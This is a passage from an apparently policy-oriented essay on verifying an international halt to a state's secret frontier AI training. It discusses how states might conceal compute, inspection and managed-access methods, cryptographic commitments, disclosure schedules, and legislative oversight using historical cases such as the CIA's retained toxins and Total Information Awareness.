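The state could also try to hide the site underground, in an ordinary factory or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a submerged cluster of this size, which would draw an estimated 150 to 200 megawatts. At a depth of 35 meters, it would probably not warm the surface of most open coastal waters enough for a satellite to detect. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and the hum they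 picked up could instead come from a wind farm.

Building an undersea data center would be hard to hide. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the necessary power cable, and others can track them. Repairs would also be a constant problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating state would do better to build underground or in a disguised industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines and deliveries look routine.

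### Money, researchers and insiders

At $25,000 a chip, the hidden cluster would cost about $5 billion, including servers and networking. A private company would struggle to spend that much without its bank, auditors or suppliers noticing, but a government can spread the spending across secret budgets and front companies, so investigators might learn more from the sellers. Smaller clusters are harder to trace, since one with a thousand chips would cost only about $50 million.

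The project would also need people who know how to train a leading model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. That is few enough for an intelligence service to watch many of the best known. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests looking for researchers whose behavior changes in ways that fit a secret project. If several specialists in large-scale training quit in the same month and moved to the same remote town, that would be worth investigating. But researchers change jobs and stop publishing for many innocent reasons.

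This method is also better at finding a big training project than a small research group. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes many more chips, so a secret group that wanted to use its discoveries would eventually become easier to find.

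Insiders can reveal what outsiders cannot see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, proposes interviewing cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as AI researchers. Scher's 2026 paper suggests offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for their whole family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

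The formula for sampling chips can also estimate the chance that someone will report a secret project. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 such people has a 39% chance of exposure each year, and one with 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. These figures are probably too high for a state program, because officials would choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. An electrician, for example, might wire the building without learning what it was for. Still, one well-placed defector can expose a program, as Hussein Kamil did in Iraq.

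### Spreading the training across many sites

A cheating state could also divide its chips among many small sites. Developers normally keep chips close together because the chips exchange so much data during training. Newer methods called DiLoCo let each site train its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then compress their changes, send them to each other and average them, which requires sending far less data between sites.

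In May 2026 Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who trained a model this way for up to two years. No site had more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit above which the draft treaty would require registration, and the sites communicated at 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American home can download. The cheapest arrangements were:

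| Training compute | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion |

The second row matches the limit in the invented state's declaration, and $31 million is a trivial sum for a government. The last row is much less certain, because the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used only 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

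Sites this small are also very inefficient for large training runs. They have too little memory for a large model, so they train a smaller one for longer than is useful. In the 10²⁶ case, the result would be about as good as a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at a single site. At the rate assumed earlier for the invented case, 75,000 chips in one hall could finish that smaller run in about eight days.

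A state with 100,000 hidden chips could instead divide them among twenty sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts, which is below the range in which satellite searches have worked well. Rahman's costs are for the tiny sites, but the paper notes that large runs need much less extra hardware when sites are bigger. For this state, using about twenty medium-sized buildings is probably a more realistic way to cheat than using thousands of tiny sites.

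Rahman concludes that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient. Monitoring internet traffic, for example, would achieve little because the sites could disguise the small amounts of data they exchange. But Rahman thinks chip registries, whistleblower programs, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make these operations detectable again. Each additional site requires more purchases and staff, and adds another place where something can go wrong. Finding one site may expose the others, although training could continue without the discovered site.

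*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where Rahman works, goes further and calls it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. This seems too confident if the operator is a government. Rahman rates chip registries and surprise inspections as "medium" in effectiveness against states, whistleblower programs as "low", and no measure as "high".

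### Sites the state won't open

Inspection is the obvious way to check a suspicious military base, but Barnett expects that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centers or visit classified research programs. They may refuse even if they have nothing forbidden there, since the same building could hold codebreaking or weapons work. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of cheating, but the rival still can't rule cheating out.

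Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. But these covered nuclear facilities that the two countries had already listed, so they offer only limited guidance for searching unlisted ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a closer equivalent. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. The right to do so may have deterred some cheating anyway, but nobody knows how a powerful state would respond if inspectors arrived at its most secret laboratory.

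A few days' notice of an inspection might be acceptable for a large AI cluster. The 100,000 hidden chips would fill 12,500 servers, and satellites could photograph the convoy of trucks needed to move them, although the state could remove a single server in a van.

The rival could also ask for evidence that reveals less. Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure, and records of where chips went. A limit on a base's power supply would be especially useful because it also limits the computing power inside:

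largest possible cluster = available power ÷ power per H100-equivalent

A base that never received or generated more than 10 megawatts could run at most about 7,700 H100s, or about 38,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were five times as efficient. In either case, if inspectors could confirm the power limit from outside the fence, they would know that the base could not be running the whole suspected cluster, without seeing the computers. The method would fail at a base with its own reactor unless the state let inspectors measure the reactor's output.

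A rival should worry more if a state refuses a limited check like this than if it refuses a tour. Teague and colleagues argue similarly that a state would look suspicious if it rejected a treaty clause on seabed microphones. An agreement could also ban interference with the rival's satellites and other surveillance, as nuclear arms treaties have since the 1970s.

### Which projects are too big to hide

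Rahman writes that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden, because they use too much power and space. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state is actively concealing them. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a project can be too small to count as frontier-scale and still be big enough to alarm a rival. Colossus already had twice as many chips in 2025 as the invented cluster, and the largest sites have grown since then.

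The disagreement depends most on how much computation a dangerous model requires. If it takes 10²⁷ operations, the rival is looking for a site that uses as much power as a small city. If better algorithms reduce the requirement to 10²⁵, a thousand chips would be enough, and they would fit in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Progress in algorithms could therefore make the search hopeless, even if satellites improved.

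Ruling out a second project also depends on how well a state could hide one, which public research has hardly tested. Epoch AI and Clymer looked for data centers whose owners mostly weren't trying to hide them. Intelligence agencies may know how well they could find those a determined state was hiding, but they have reason to keep that secret.

Detection also depends on when the state built the site. A rival that was already watching during construction would have had a much better chance of noticing it. If the state finished before anyone was suspicious, the rival can still search archived satellite images, but it first needs some idea of where to look.

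## Deciding what to declassify and what to protect

The state could spare its rival much of this search by opening its bases, budgets and records. Even an honest state would hesitate, because the rival would learn far more than whether the program had stopped. The access a rival needs to catch cheating may also show it how to win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

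### The transparency-security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period, building costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The watcher notices an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*, and everyone notices a successful one. Let *S* be what the two sides together gain from an agreement, and *G* how much better off a cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment. If later payoffs count about as much as present ones, an agreement can deter cheating when:

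[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The term in brackets is the chance that the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement. Suppose *S* is $40 billion, *G* is $100 billion and *k* is $2 billion. If a secret program has a 20% chance of success in each period, the rival has to notice at least 31% of unfinished attempts. If the chance is only 10%, the rival has to notice at least 11%.

This minimum is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the rival must not gain more by exploiting what its inspectors saw than by keeping the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth $16 billion more to the rival than a conflict, and each 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets that would be worth $4 billion to it in that conflict. The maximum is then 40%, so any level of detection between 31% and 40% would work. If the secrets are worth $6 billion per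 10 points instead, the maximum falls to 27%, which is below the 31% minimum, so no level of access works.

In the model, some agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting the weapon is. But the model unrealistically assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Inspecting Saddam's palaces would have revealed how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents. American officials largely took his refusals as a sign of guilt. States may also resist inspections to hide weakness. Britain did so in the early 1930s partly because its arms stocks had run down, and the head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government whose secret AI program had achieved little might hide that for the same reason.

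These cases show that leaders worried about the trade-off, but it is harder to show that the worry decided the outcome. Saddam, for example, also had reason to think that sanctions would continue whatever he revealed. Politics can also change how much access states accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, and that states that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

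### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
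| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states accepted | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last box the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Only the inner workings of an AI system might show whether it was military, and states would refuse to reveal those. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess.

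But their forecast concerns limits on military AI. Inspectors verifying a halt on all large training runs don't need to tell military models from civilian ones, because the halt covers both. They can also easily recognize a data hall whose power has been cut. Sealed sites are therefore more like warships and aircraft, where states have managed inspections by restricting where inspectors could go and for how long.

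Data centers that keep running are still a problem because one building may serve both a spy agency and a hospital. The state could move its most sensitive work elsewhere before letting inspectors in, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But moving chips just before an inspection looks like hiding them, so the state would need to record every move and let inspectors count the chips at both sites.

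### Ranking the program's secrets

The table ranks eight kinds of secret, starting with those the state should release first. The order is a judgment about how much each release would prove compared with how much harm it would do.

| Secret | What disclosure helps prove | What it could cost | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the program | That there was something to stop | Embarrassment; other states may start programs | Publish |
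| Total chips | Whether the declaration matches purchases | Reveals industrial strength or weakness | Publish exactly |
| Power use | Whether activity fell when the state said it did | Reveals when the state is busiest | Publish totals; show meter readings to inspectors |
| Site locations | Whether the listed chips exist | Helps an attacker choose targets | Give to the rival privately |
| Past training runs | Whether chip time adds up, and what the program produced | Reveals which experiments were worth their cost | Seal the records now and open some later |
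| Model capabilities | How dangerous a restart would be | Reveals weapons uses; may spur the rival | Give results of agreed tests only |
| Algorithms | Very little about whether work has stopped | Helps the rival train better models | Keep secret |
| Weights | Almost nothing about whether work has stopped | Gives the rival the finished model | Keep secret |

Rounding the chip total would make it nearly useless. If a state rounded to the nearest 100,000, its figure could be off by as many as 50,000 chips, half the number in the suspected cluster.

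The items in the last two rows matter most to a government that fears theft. It can protect them without weakening the proof much, because inspectors don't need an old model's weights to tell whether chips are training a new one.

### Data centers as military targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and landing near the third, in Bahrain (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

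In July the Guards claimed another attack, saying they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, 2026). Amazon said in September that it could not restart several of the sites hit in March (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) also reports attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine.

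Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, but that did not protect these three. A capable rival probably already knows the address of a very large site. Brookings points out that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so a floor plan that marks them could help an attacker more than an address would. The floor plans and power line maps are therefore the riskiest items in the first-week disclosure described earlier. Inspectors could read them at the site without taking copies.

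A small or disguised site is different, since secrecy may be its only protection. The invented state also has all its declared chips in ten buildings. A rival that wanted to make the halt permanent might be tempted to destroy those buildings once it knew exactly what they held. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is meant to rule out this kind of betrayal. In 2023, Baker took comfort from the fact that states had shared the locations of nuclear sites. That was before the strikes in the Gulf, although the shared locations included nuclear weapon bases, which were obvious targets too.

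### When disclosure restarts the race

Soviet spies had reported on the American atomic bomb project for years before August 1945. But Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority only after Hiroshima, when he created a special committee to run it. The explosion had shown that a bomb would work and was worth the money.

News of a very capable AI model could have a similar effect. Suppose the rival thinks a certain approach has a 20% chance of producing a system worth $100 billion, and that trying it would cost $40 billion. The expected value is $20 billion, less than the cost, so the rival doesn't try it. If the halting state then explains what it gave up and reveals that this approach worked, the rival might raise its estimate to 60%. The expected value would rise to $60 billion, giving the rival a reason to start.

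The rival needs to know which models exist, which is why the invented state's declaration includes an annex of trained models. The annex can identify each model by a code number and its approximate training compute, and omit what the model can do and how the researchers built it. Without those details, the rival is less able to judge how dangerous a restart would be, so the two governments might agree on a few tests and exchange only whether each model passed.

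### Managed access

A state often wants to prove one fact about a building that contains many secrets. With managed access, the two sides first agree on a question, such as whether the chips in Hall 4 are the ones on the list. Staff then switch off screens, lock away papers and cover equipment unrelated to the question. Escorts lead the inspectors to their chosen racks by an agreed route. If the staff won't open a cabinet, they have to offer another way to answer the question, such as measuring the cabinet's power use.

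The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out rules of this kind, and the IAEA uses managed access at nuclear sites. Managed access is the closest to ready of the methods described here, and a state could use it for [the counts and seals that come first at declared data centers](#). An experienced engineer could still learn a lot from the cooling and cabling in a hall.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

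In the 1980s the United States wanted to check that a Soviet factory was no longer making missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The factory still made permitted missiles, whose design was secret. Coe and Vaynman describe the American solution, a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones. The sensor helped both governments accept inspections, after an earlier American proposal for access anywhere at any time had alarmed even American officials.

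A similar device in a data center could monitor the power supply and show inspectors a red light if the pattern looked like training, without revealing the readings. The agreement would have to fix the threshold in advance, because if inspectors could choose a new one each time, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow a secret number to about a thousandth of its range.

Each side also has to trust the box. The state may fear that it secretly transmits data, and the rival may fear that the state has rigged it. One remedy is to build ten identical boxes, install five at random and let both sides take the other five apart. If someone had tampered with two of the ten, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one.

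Such a box could use the detection programs from the 2026 power tests, but Baker and colleagues list the sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design or find. No such box is ready yet for two rival governments to rely on.

### Fingerprints of sealed records

A cryptographic commitment lets the state fix its records now and reveal selected ones later. It uses hashes, the short fingerprints that the state could also publish for its job log:

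1. The state adds a long random number to each record, so that the rival can't guess a short entry and test the guess against its hash.
2. A computer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains.
3. The state publishes that last hash, which reveals nothing about the records.
4. Later, the rival picks a record. The state reveals it, along with its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the published one.

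If the log has ten million records, opening one takes 24 extra hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. The rival learns nothing about the other records.

Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a scheme of this kind for nuclear weapon declarations in 2019. A state would commit to a full list of its weapons and sites at the start and reveal it step by step as trust grew. The rival could ask to see the entries for a region where it already had good intelligence. A state that had left out a site there could not change its list to add it.

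Software companies use hashes every day, so a state could publish a hash of its records this week. Others could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the records since, but only an outside check could expose records that were false when the state wrote them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the state wants to prove how many chip-hours it spent on training without revealing the size of any one job. For a job of *x* chip-hours, it picks a secret random number *r* and publishes:

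*C* = *gˣ* × *hʳ*

Here *g* and *h* are public values in a number system where nobody can work backward from *C* to *x*. Multiplying the published values for all the jobs adds up the exponents:

*C*₁ × *C*₂ × … = *g* to the power (sum of *x*) × *h* to the power (sum of *r*)

The state reveals the two sums, and the rival checks that they give the same product. The state must also prove that no job has a negative size, or it could cancel out a large run with a fictitious negative one. If the total is secret too, the state can prove that it is below a limit, such as the 7 million chip-hours that a run of 10²⁵ operations would take.

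Some cryptocurrencies already use this arithmetic to hide the size of payments, so proofs about totals are practical today. Proving that a computer trained a large model as declared is much harder. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a large training run involves billions of passes. For now, re-running a sample of the training is more realistic.

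### A trusted third party

A neutral inspector could see everything and tell the rival only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman say that in principle this eliminates the trade-off, but it is hard to find an inspector both sides trust. They note that the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, so a government with secrets to protect has good reason to question whom the inspectors work for.

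The IAEA has done this job for nuclear material for decades, but AI has no comparable organization. The jointly inspected data center that Harack and colleagues propose could do part of the job, since it would check secret data and release only the results.

A bare verdict of "compliant" would also leave the rival's leaders with no evidence of their own if they had to defend the halt to skeptics at home.

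### What the United States revealed about its nuclear weapons

The United States has released important totals from its secret nuclear weapons program while protecting the weapon designs. In December 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, disclosed how much weapons-grade plutonium the country had made and revealed 204 nuclear tests that it had never announced. In February 1996 the Department of Energy published a fuller account of the plutonium. *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* reported that the government had made or acquired 111.4 metric tons between 1944 and 1994 and still had 99.5.

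The department's account listed 2.8 tons of plutonium, or about 2.5% of the total, as "inventory differences", meaning gaps between the recorded and measured amounts. At a few kilograms per bomb, that was enough for hundreds of weapons. Publishing the gap was still better than hiding it, since a perfect balance after fifty years of factory work would have been hard to believe. The department gave a single figure for the plutonium in the military's warheads and at the Texas plant that assembles them, without saying how much each type of weapon contained.

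The warhead total took longer to declassify. In May 2010 the government announced that it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile as of September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967, and gave figures for the years in between. It kept the number of each type and their locations secret. It said only that several thousand more warheads were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

The Federation of American Scientists had already estimated the American stockpile at about 5,200 warheads, so a well-informed rival probably learned little from the official figure that it could use in a war. Britain announced a ceiling of 225 warheads later the same month. Russia has never published an equivalent total. The United States could also easily stop publishing its figure, as the first Trump administration did in 2019 before the Biden administration resumed in 2021. A state that wants its rival to rely on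 yearly figures should commit to publishing them in the agreement.

Foreign inspectors did not check any of these totals, so publishing them is a better precedent for deciding what to release than for convincing other states that the figures are true.

### Who may release a secret

In the United States, the president can declassify most national security information. A 2009 executive order also allows the official who classified the information to declassify it, as well as that official's successor or supervisor and others whom an agency has authorized. Nuclear weapons information has its own law, and declassifying the warhead total required the agreement of both the Energy and Defense Departments. No such law covers AI, so a president could release facts about a secret AI program more easily than facts about nuclear weapons.

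Some limits on disclosure remain. Before the Defense Department makes information about a special access program public, it normally has to give congressional committees 14 days' notice. Companies that worked on the program may own some of the secrets, and federal law punishes officials who release trade secrets without authority. Allies may have supplied other information on condition that it stay secret. In China, either the body that classified a secret or a higher authority can declassify it.

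A government can also show a secret to a rival without declassifying it. The United States has a separate process for sharing classified information with foreign governments, although sharing it with an adversary would need exceptional approval. A similar process would let the hypothetical state give its rival a list of addresses without making the list public.

Any partial release leads people to suspect that the state has picked the flattering parts. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts and dissents in the secret version. Readers who later saw parts of the secret version had good reason to distrust the next release.

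Even honest states will withhold some records because disclosing them would be harmful, so a rival cannot treat every gap as proof of cheating. This lets a cheating state withhold evidence without standing out from honest ones. A state can reduce this problem by announcing its rules for withholding information before anyone knows which records they will cover. It should also mark every omission with its size and the reason for it, and let the rival choose which sealed records to open. Cleared domestic auditors could read the rest.

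### A disclosure schedule for the invented case

The invented state might release its secrets in this order:

| When | What it releases | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the announcement | The planned disclosures and the rules for withholding | Legislative committees |
| Day 1 | The program's existence, the date work stopped, the exact chip total, total server power of 1.3 gigawatts, and one hash covering all its records | Everyone |
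| Week 1 | Ten addresses, chip serial numbers, meter readings, and the annex of trained models by code number; floor plans to read on site | The rival's inspectors |
| Month 1 | 3,000 job records that the inspectors choose at random, with the users' names removed | The rival's inspectors |
| Month 3 | The date and computation of each past training run above the limit | The rival's government |
| Month 6 | Whether each unreleased model passed the agreed tests | The rival's government, through a third party |
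| Year 1 | New chip and power totals, and a list of what remains secret and why | Everyone |
| No planned date | Algorithms and weights | Nobody |

The Day 1 hash also covers the code and weights. To check later whether a running site is using an approved model, inspectors can have a secure computer hash the model there and compare the result with the Day 1 hash, without anyone seeing the weights. Any further training would change the hash.

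As with the chip count, if 0.1% of the records in the log are false, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would then have to recognize it as false, for example by comparing it with the power readings for that hall and hour.

The state should make each stage of disclosure depend on how the previous one went. If its addresses leak in the second week, it can stop before revealing anything about its past training runs. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union similarly allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. The rival could also publish a hash of its own records on Day 1, so that both sides have records to reveal later.

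The schedule must also deal with any site the state considers too secret to list. Suppose the state does have another 100,000 chips, which break codes at a military base. It should publish a total of 1,100,000 chips on Day 1, though the ten listed addresses account for only 1,000,000. The rival would then know exactly how many chips it had not seen, and could ask for a limited check, such as a cap on the base's power supply. If the state published 1,000,000 instead, a single supplier's invoice could later make an innocent site look like the secret AI project the rival had suspected.

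## Convincing the state's own legislature and public

The invented state can publish an honest total of 1,100,000 chips only if its leader knows about the 100,000 at the military base. Secret programs limit who knows what even inside a government, so the leader may not know everyone who has to stop work. Before vouching for a halt, the leader has to find out whether the people running the chips received the order and obeyed it. Parts of two secret American programs survived public decisions to end them, one because CIA officers disobeyed and the other because Congress had quietly allowed some of the work to continue.

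### The toxins the CIA kept

On February 14, 1970, President Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The CIA's director was among the officials who received both decisions in writing. Five years later the agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. A Senate committee led by Frank Church held hearings on how this had happened and published the transcript in *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

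The CIA had worked with the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1952. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project, and they wrote very little down. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and a senior deputy recalled giving clear instructions for the Army to destroy the CIA's stock. A branch chief told Fort Detrick to destroy what it held for the agency, but left out the shellfish toxin, which was by then in a CIA laboratory. He had decided to keep the toxin because it was expensive and difficult to extract and no more would be available. Neither he nor the project officer told their immediate superior.

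Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the toxin in 1970, told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to search for and destroy such materials. Time reported that the order should apparently have come through Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the CIA's technical services. Helms may well have believed that the whole agency had given up its toxins, but the instruction that reached Fort Detrick covered only what was stored there.

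No Defense Department inventory listed the 11 grams, and Church asked why. Robert Andrews, a Pentagon legal adviser, told the Church Committee that the first request for an inventory went out on January 9, but the first inventory was apparently dated February 17, three days after the toxin order. Anything that left the laboratory before the count would not have appeared in it.

The CIA found the toxin because a later director, William Colby, kept telling staff to report questionable past activities. In April 1975 an officer who had not worked directly on the project described the work at Fort Detrick. People who remembered the work thought the Army had destroyed everything, but nobody could find a record of this, so the CIA searched its own storerooms. On May 20 it found the toxin in a vault of about 8 by 10 feet.

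An engineer could reason about a model much as the branch chief reasoned about the toxin. If the model cost $500 million to train and fit on one hard drive, keeping a copy might seem like common sense.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Total Information Awareness. It was developing software to search government and commercial records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. The public learned about it that November, and many people objected to the government searching ordinary Americans' records. Congress restricted the program in February 2003. In September it cut off the funding and closed the DARPA office in charge.

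The same law let work continue on certain tools for counterterrorism and foreign intelligence. Its public text limited their use against Americans, but only a classified annex described the tools. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's main components had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency (NSA) and been renamed Basketball and Topsail. That month Senator Ron Wyden asked intelligence chiefs at a public hearing whether parts of the program had moved to other agencies. The director of national intelligence said that he didn't know, and his deputy offered to answer in closed session.

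Work continued without anyone disobeying Congress, because the legislators who wrote the annex had approved the exception. But a citizen who read that Congress had ended Total Information Awareness would reasonably have thought the work was over. A law that halts an AI program could mislead people in the same way.

### Checking that the program obeyed

The leader of the invented state could reduce these risks by having staff count the chips and the copies of each model before telling them about the halt. The written order should then go directly to the head of every team, as well as down the chain of command. Each head would reply with a list of what the team had stopped and everything it still held. A search team that reports to the leader rather than the program's director would check the replies. A short amnesty could encourage people to hand over forgotten drives.

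Even a reliable organization will probably have gaps in compliance. If each of 20 teams has a 98% chance of obeying completely, the chance that they all do is only 67%.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests institutions that would make obedience easier to check. They are designed for a running government project, so the state would ideally create them before it needs to halt. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models. A specialized internal audit team would examine how the project managed risk. Staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. The project would also have an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such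 messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

However, a leader may prefer not to know whether a program has really stopped. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office behind Total Information Awareness, had earlier been President Reagan's national security adviser. He testified in 1987 that he had deliberately not told Reagan that profits from the Iranian arms sales were going to the Contras, so that Reagan could deny knowing. Legislators should therefore ask what a leader did to check a halt, as well as whether the leader believes it is real.

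### What Congress could find out

The United States has some of the most developed machinery for overseeing secret programs, but each part of it has gaps.

| Check | What it could confirm about a halt | How Congress could stay uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on special access programs | Whether the program's stated purpose and budget have changed | The description is vague, or another department runs the work |
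| Briefings on waived programs | The same, for the most secret programs | Only a few members and staff hear them |
| Gang of Eight notification | Whether the government still uses its models in covert operations | It may not cover research at home |
| Inspectors general | Whether staff obeyed, judging by logs and interviews | The department's head stops the inquiry, or the president dismisses the inspector |
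| Control of funds | Whether spending on chips, power and staff has fallen | The money comes from another account or an earlier year |

The Defense Department reports to congressional committees on its special access programs every year, and normally has to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The defense secretary can waive some of this reporting for a particular program. Patell and Guest explain that the department may then share the information only with the chair, ranking member, staff director and designated security manager of the defense and intelligence committees. In that case, around a dozen of the 535 members of Congress receive it.

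The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders in both chambers of Congress and each party's senior member on each of the two intelligence committees. The president normally has to tell the full intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can tell only these eight. After 180 days, the president can keep excluding the others by notifying the eight that the circumstances still apply. Patell and Guest point out that this could keep the rest of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest abolishing the extension and setting firm deadlines for late notifications. But the law defines covert action as secretly influencing conditions abroad, so training a model in the United States probably wouldn't qualify.

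Legislators who are briefed on a secret program may not be able to evaluate it. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the program without being able to consult his staff. He added that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness.

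An inspector general has staff who can spend months reading logs and interviewing engineers, so this office is probably the best placed to check whether people obeyed. But the defense secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, though he or she must explain why to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

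Controlling funds is more useful for stopping a program from growing than for stopping work on chips it already has. The suspected 100,000 chips would use about $68 million of electricity a year at the $60 price assumed earlier, an amount that would be easy to miss in a defense budget of about a trillion dollars. The Pentagon also usually has two years to commit its research money and three years to commit its procurement money, so a program could continue for some time after Congress stopped funding it.

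Congress can appoint a special committee to investigate, as it did in 1975, but that committee did not see everything. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, the CIA withheld records of $35,000 in hush money it had paid to the killers of General René Schneider, the commander of Chile's armed forces.

### Ending waivers for AI programs

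Patell and Guest propose that the Defense Department bar waived status for any program derived from AI. A stronger version would change the law to forbid waivers for certain kinds of AI-derived weapons. Their proposal is aimed at weapons that a powerful AI might help invent, but it would also help with a halt because whole committees would learn about the work. With more members informed, there would be a better chance that one of them understood the work or objected to it.

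A law would be more dependable than a department policy, which the department could reverse as easily as it adopted it. Depending on the law's wording, an official could avoid the ban by describing a training cluster as "advanced data analysis." A rule based on hardware would be harder to evade. For example, Congress could forbid waivers for any program that uses more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever its purpose.

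Patell and Guest warn that changing the rules could lead other countries to think the United States expects to have such weapons soon. This is less of a problem for a government that has already announced a halt, because the announcement revealed that it had a program.

### States without an independent legislature

A government with no independent legislature still has to know whether its own officials obeyed. China's National People's Congress approves the budget but does not act as a check on the Communist Party, which relies on its own discipline inspectors. These inspectors can be powerful. In June 2024, for example, the Party expelled two former defense ministers for corruption. So the leadership might learn fairly reliably whether a laboratory had ignored an order to halt. But outsiders would have no good way to tell a real investigation from a political purge, and no opposition party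 could contradict the official account. To convince outsiders, such a state would have to rely more on foreign inspectors.

### What citizens could see

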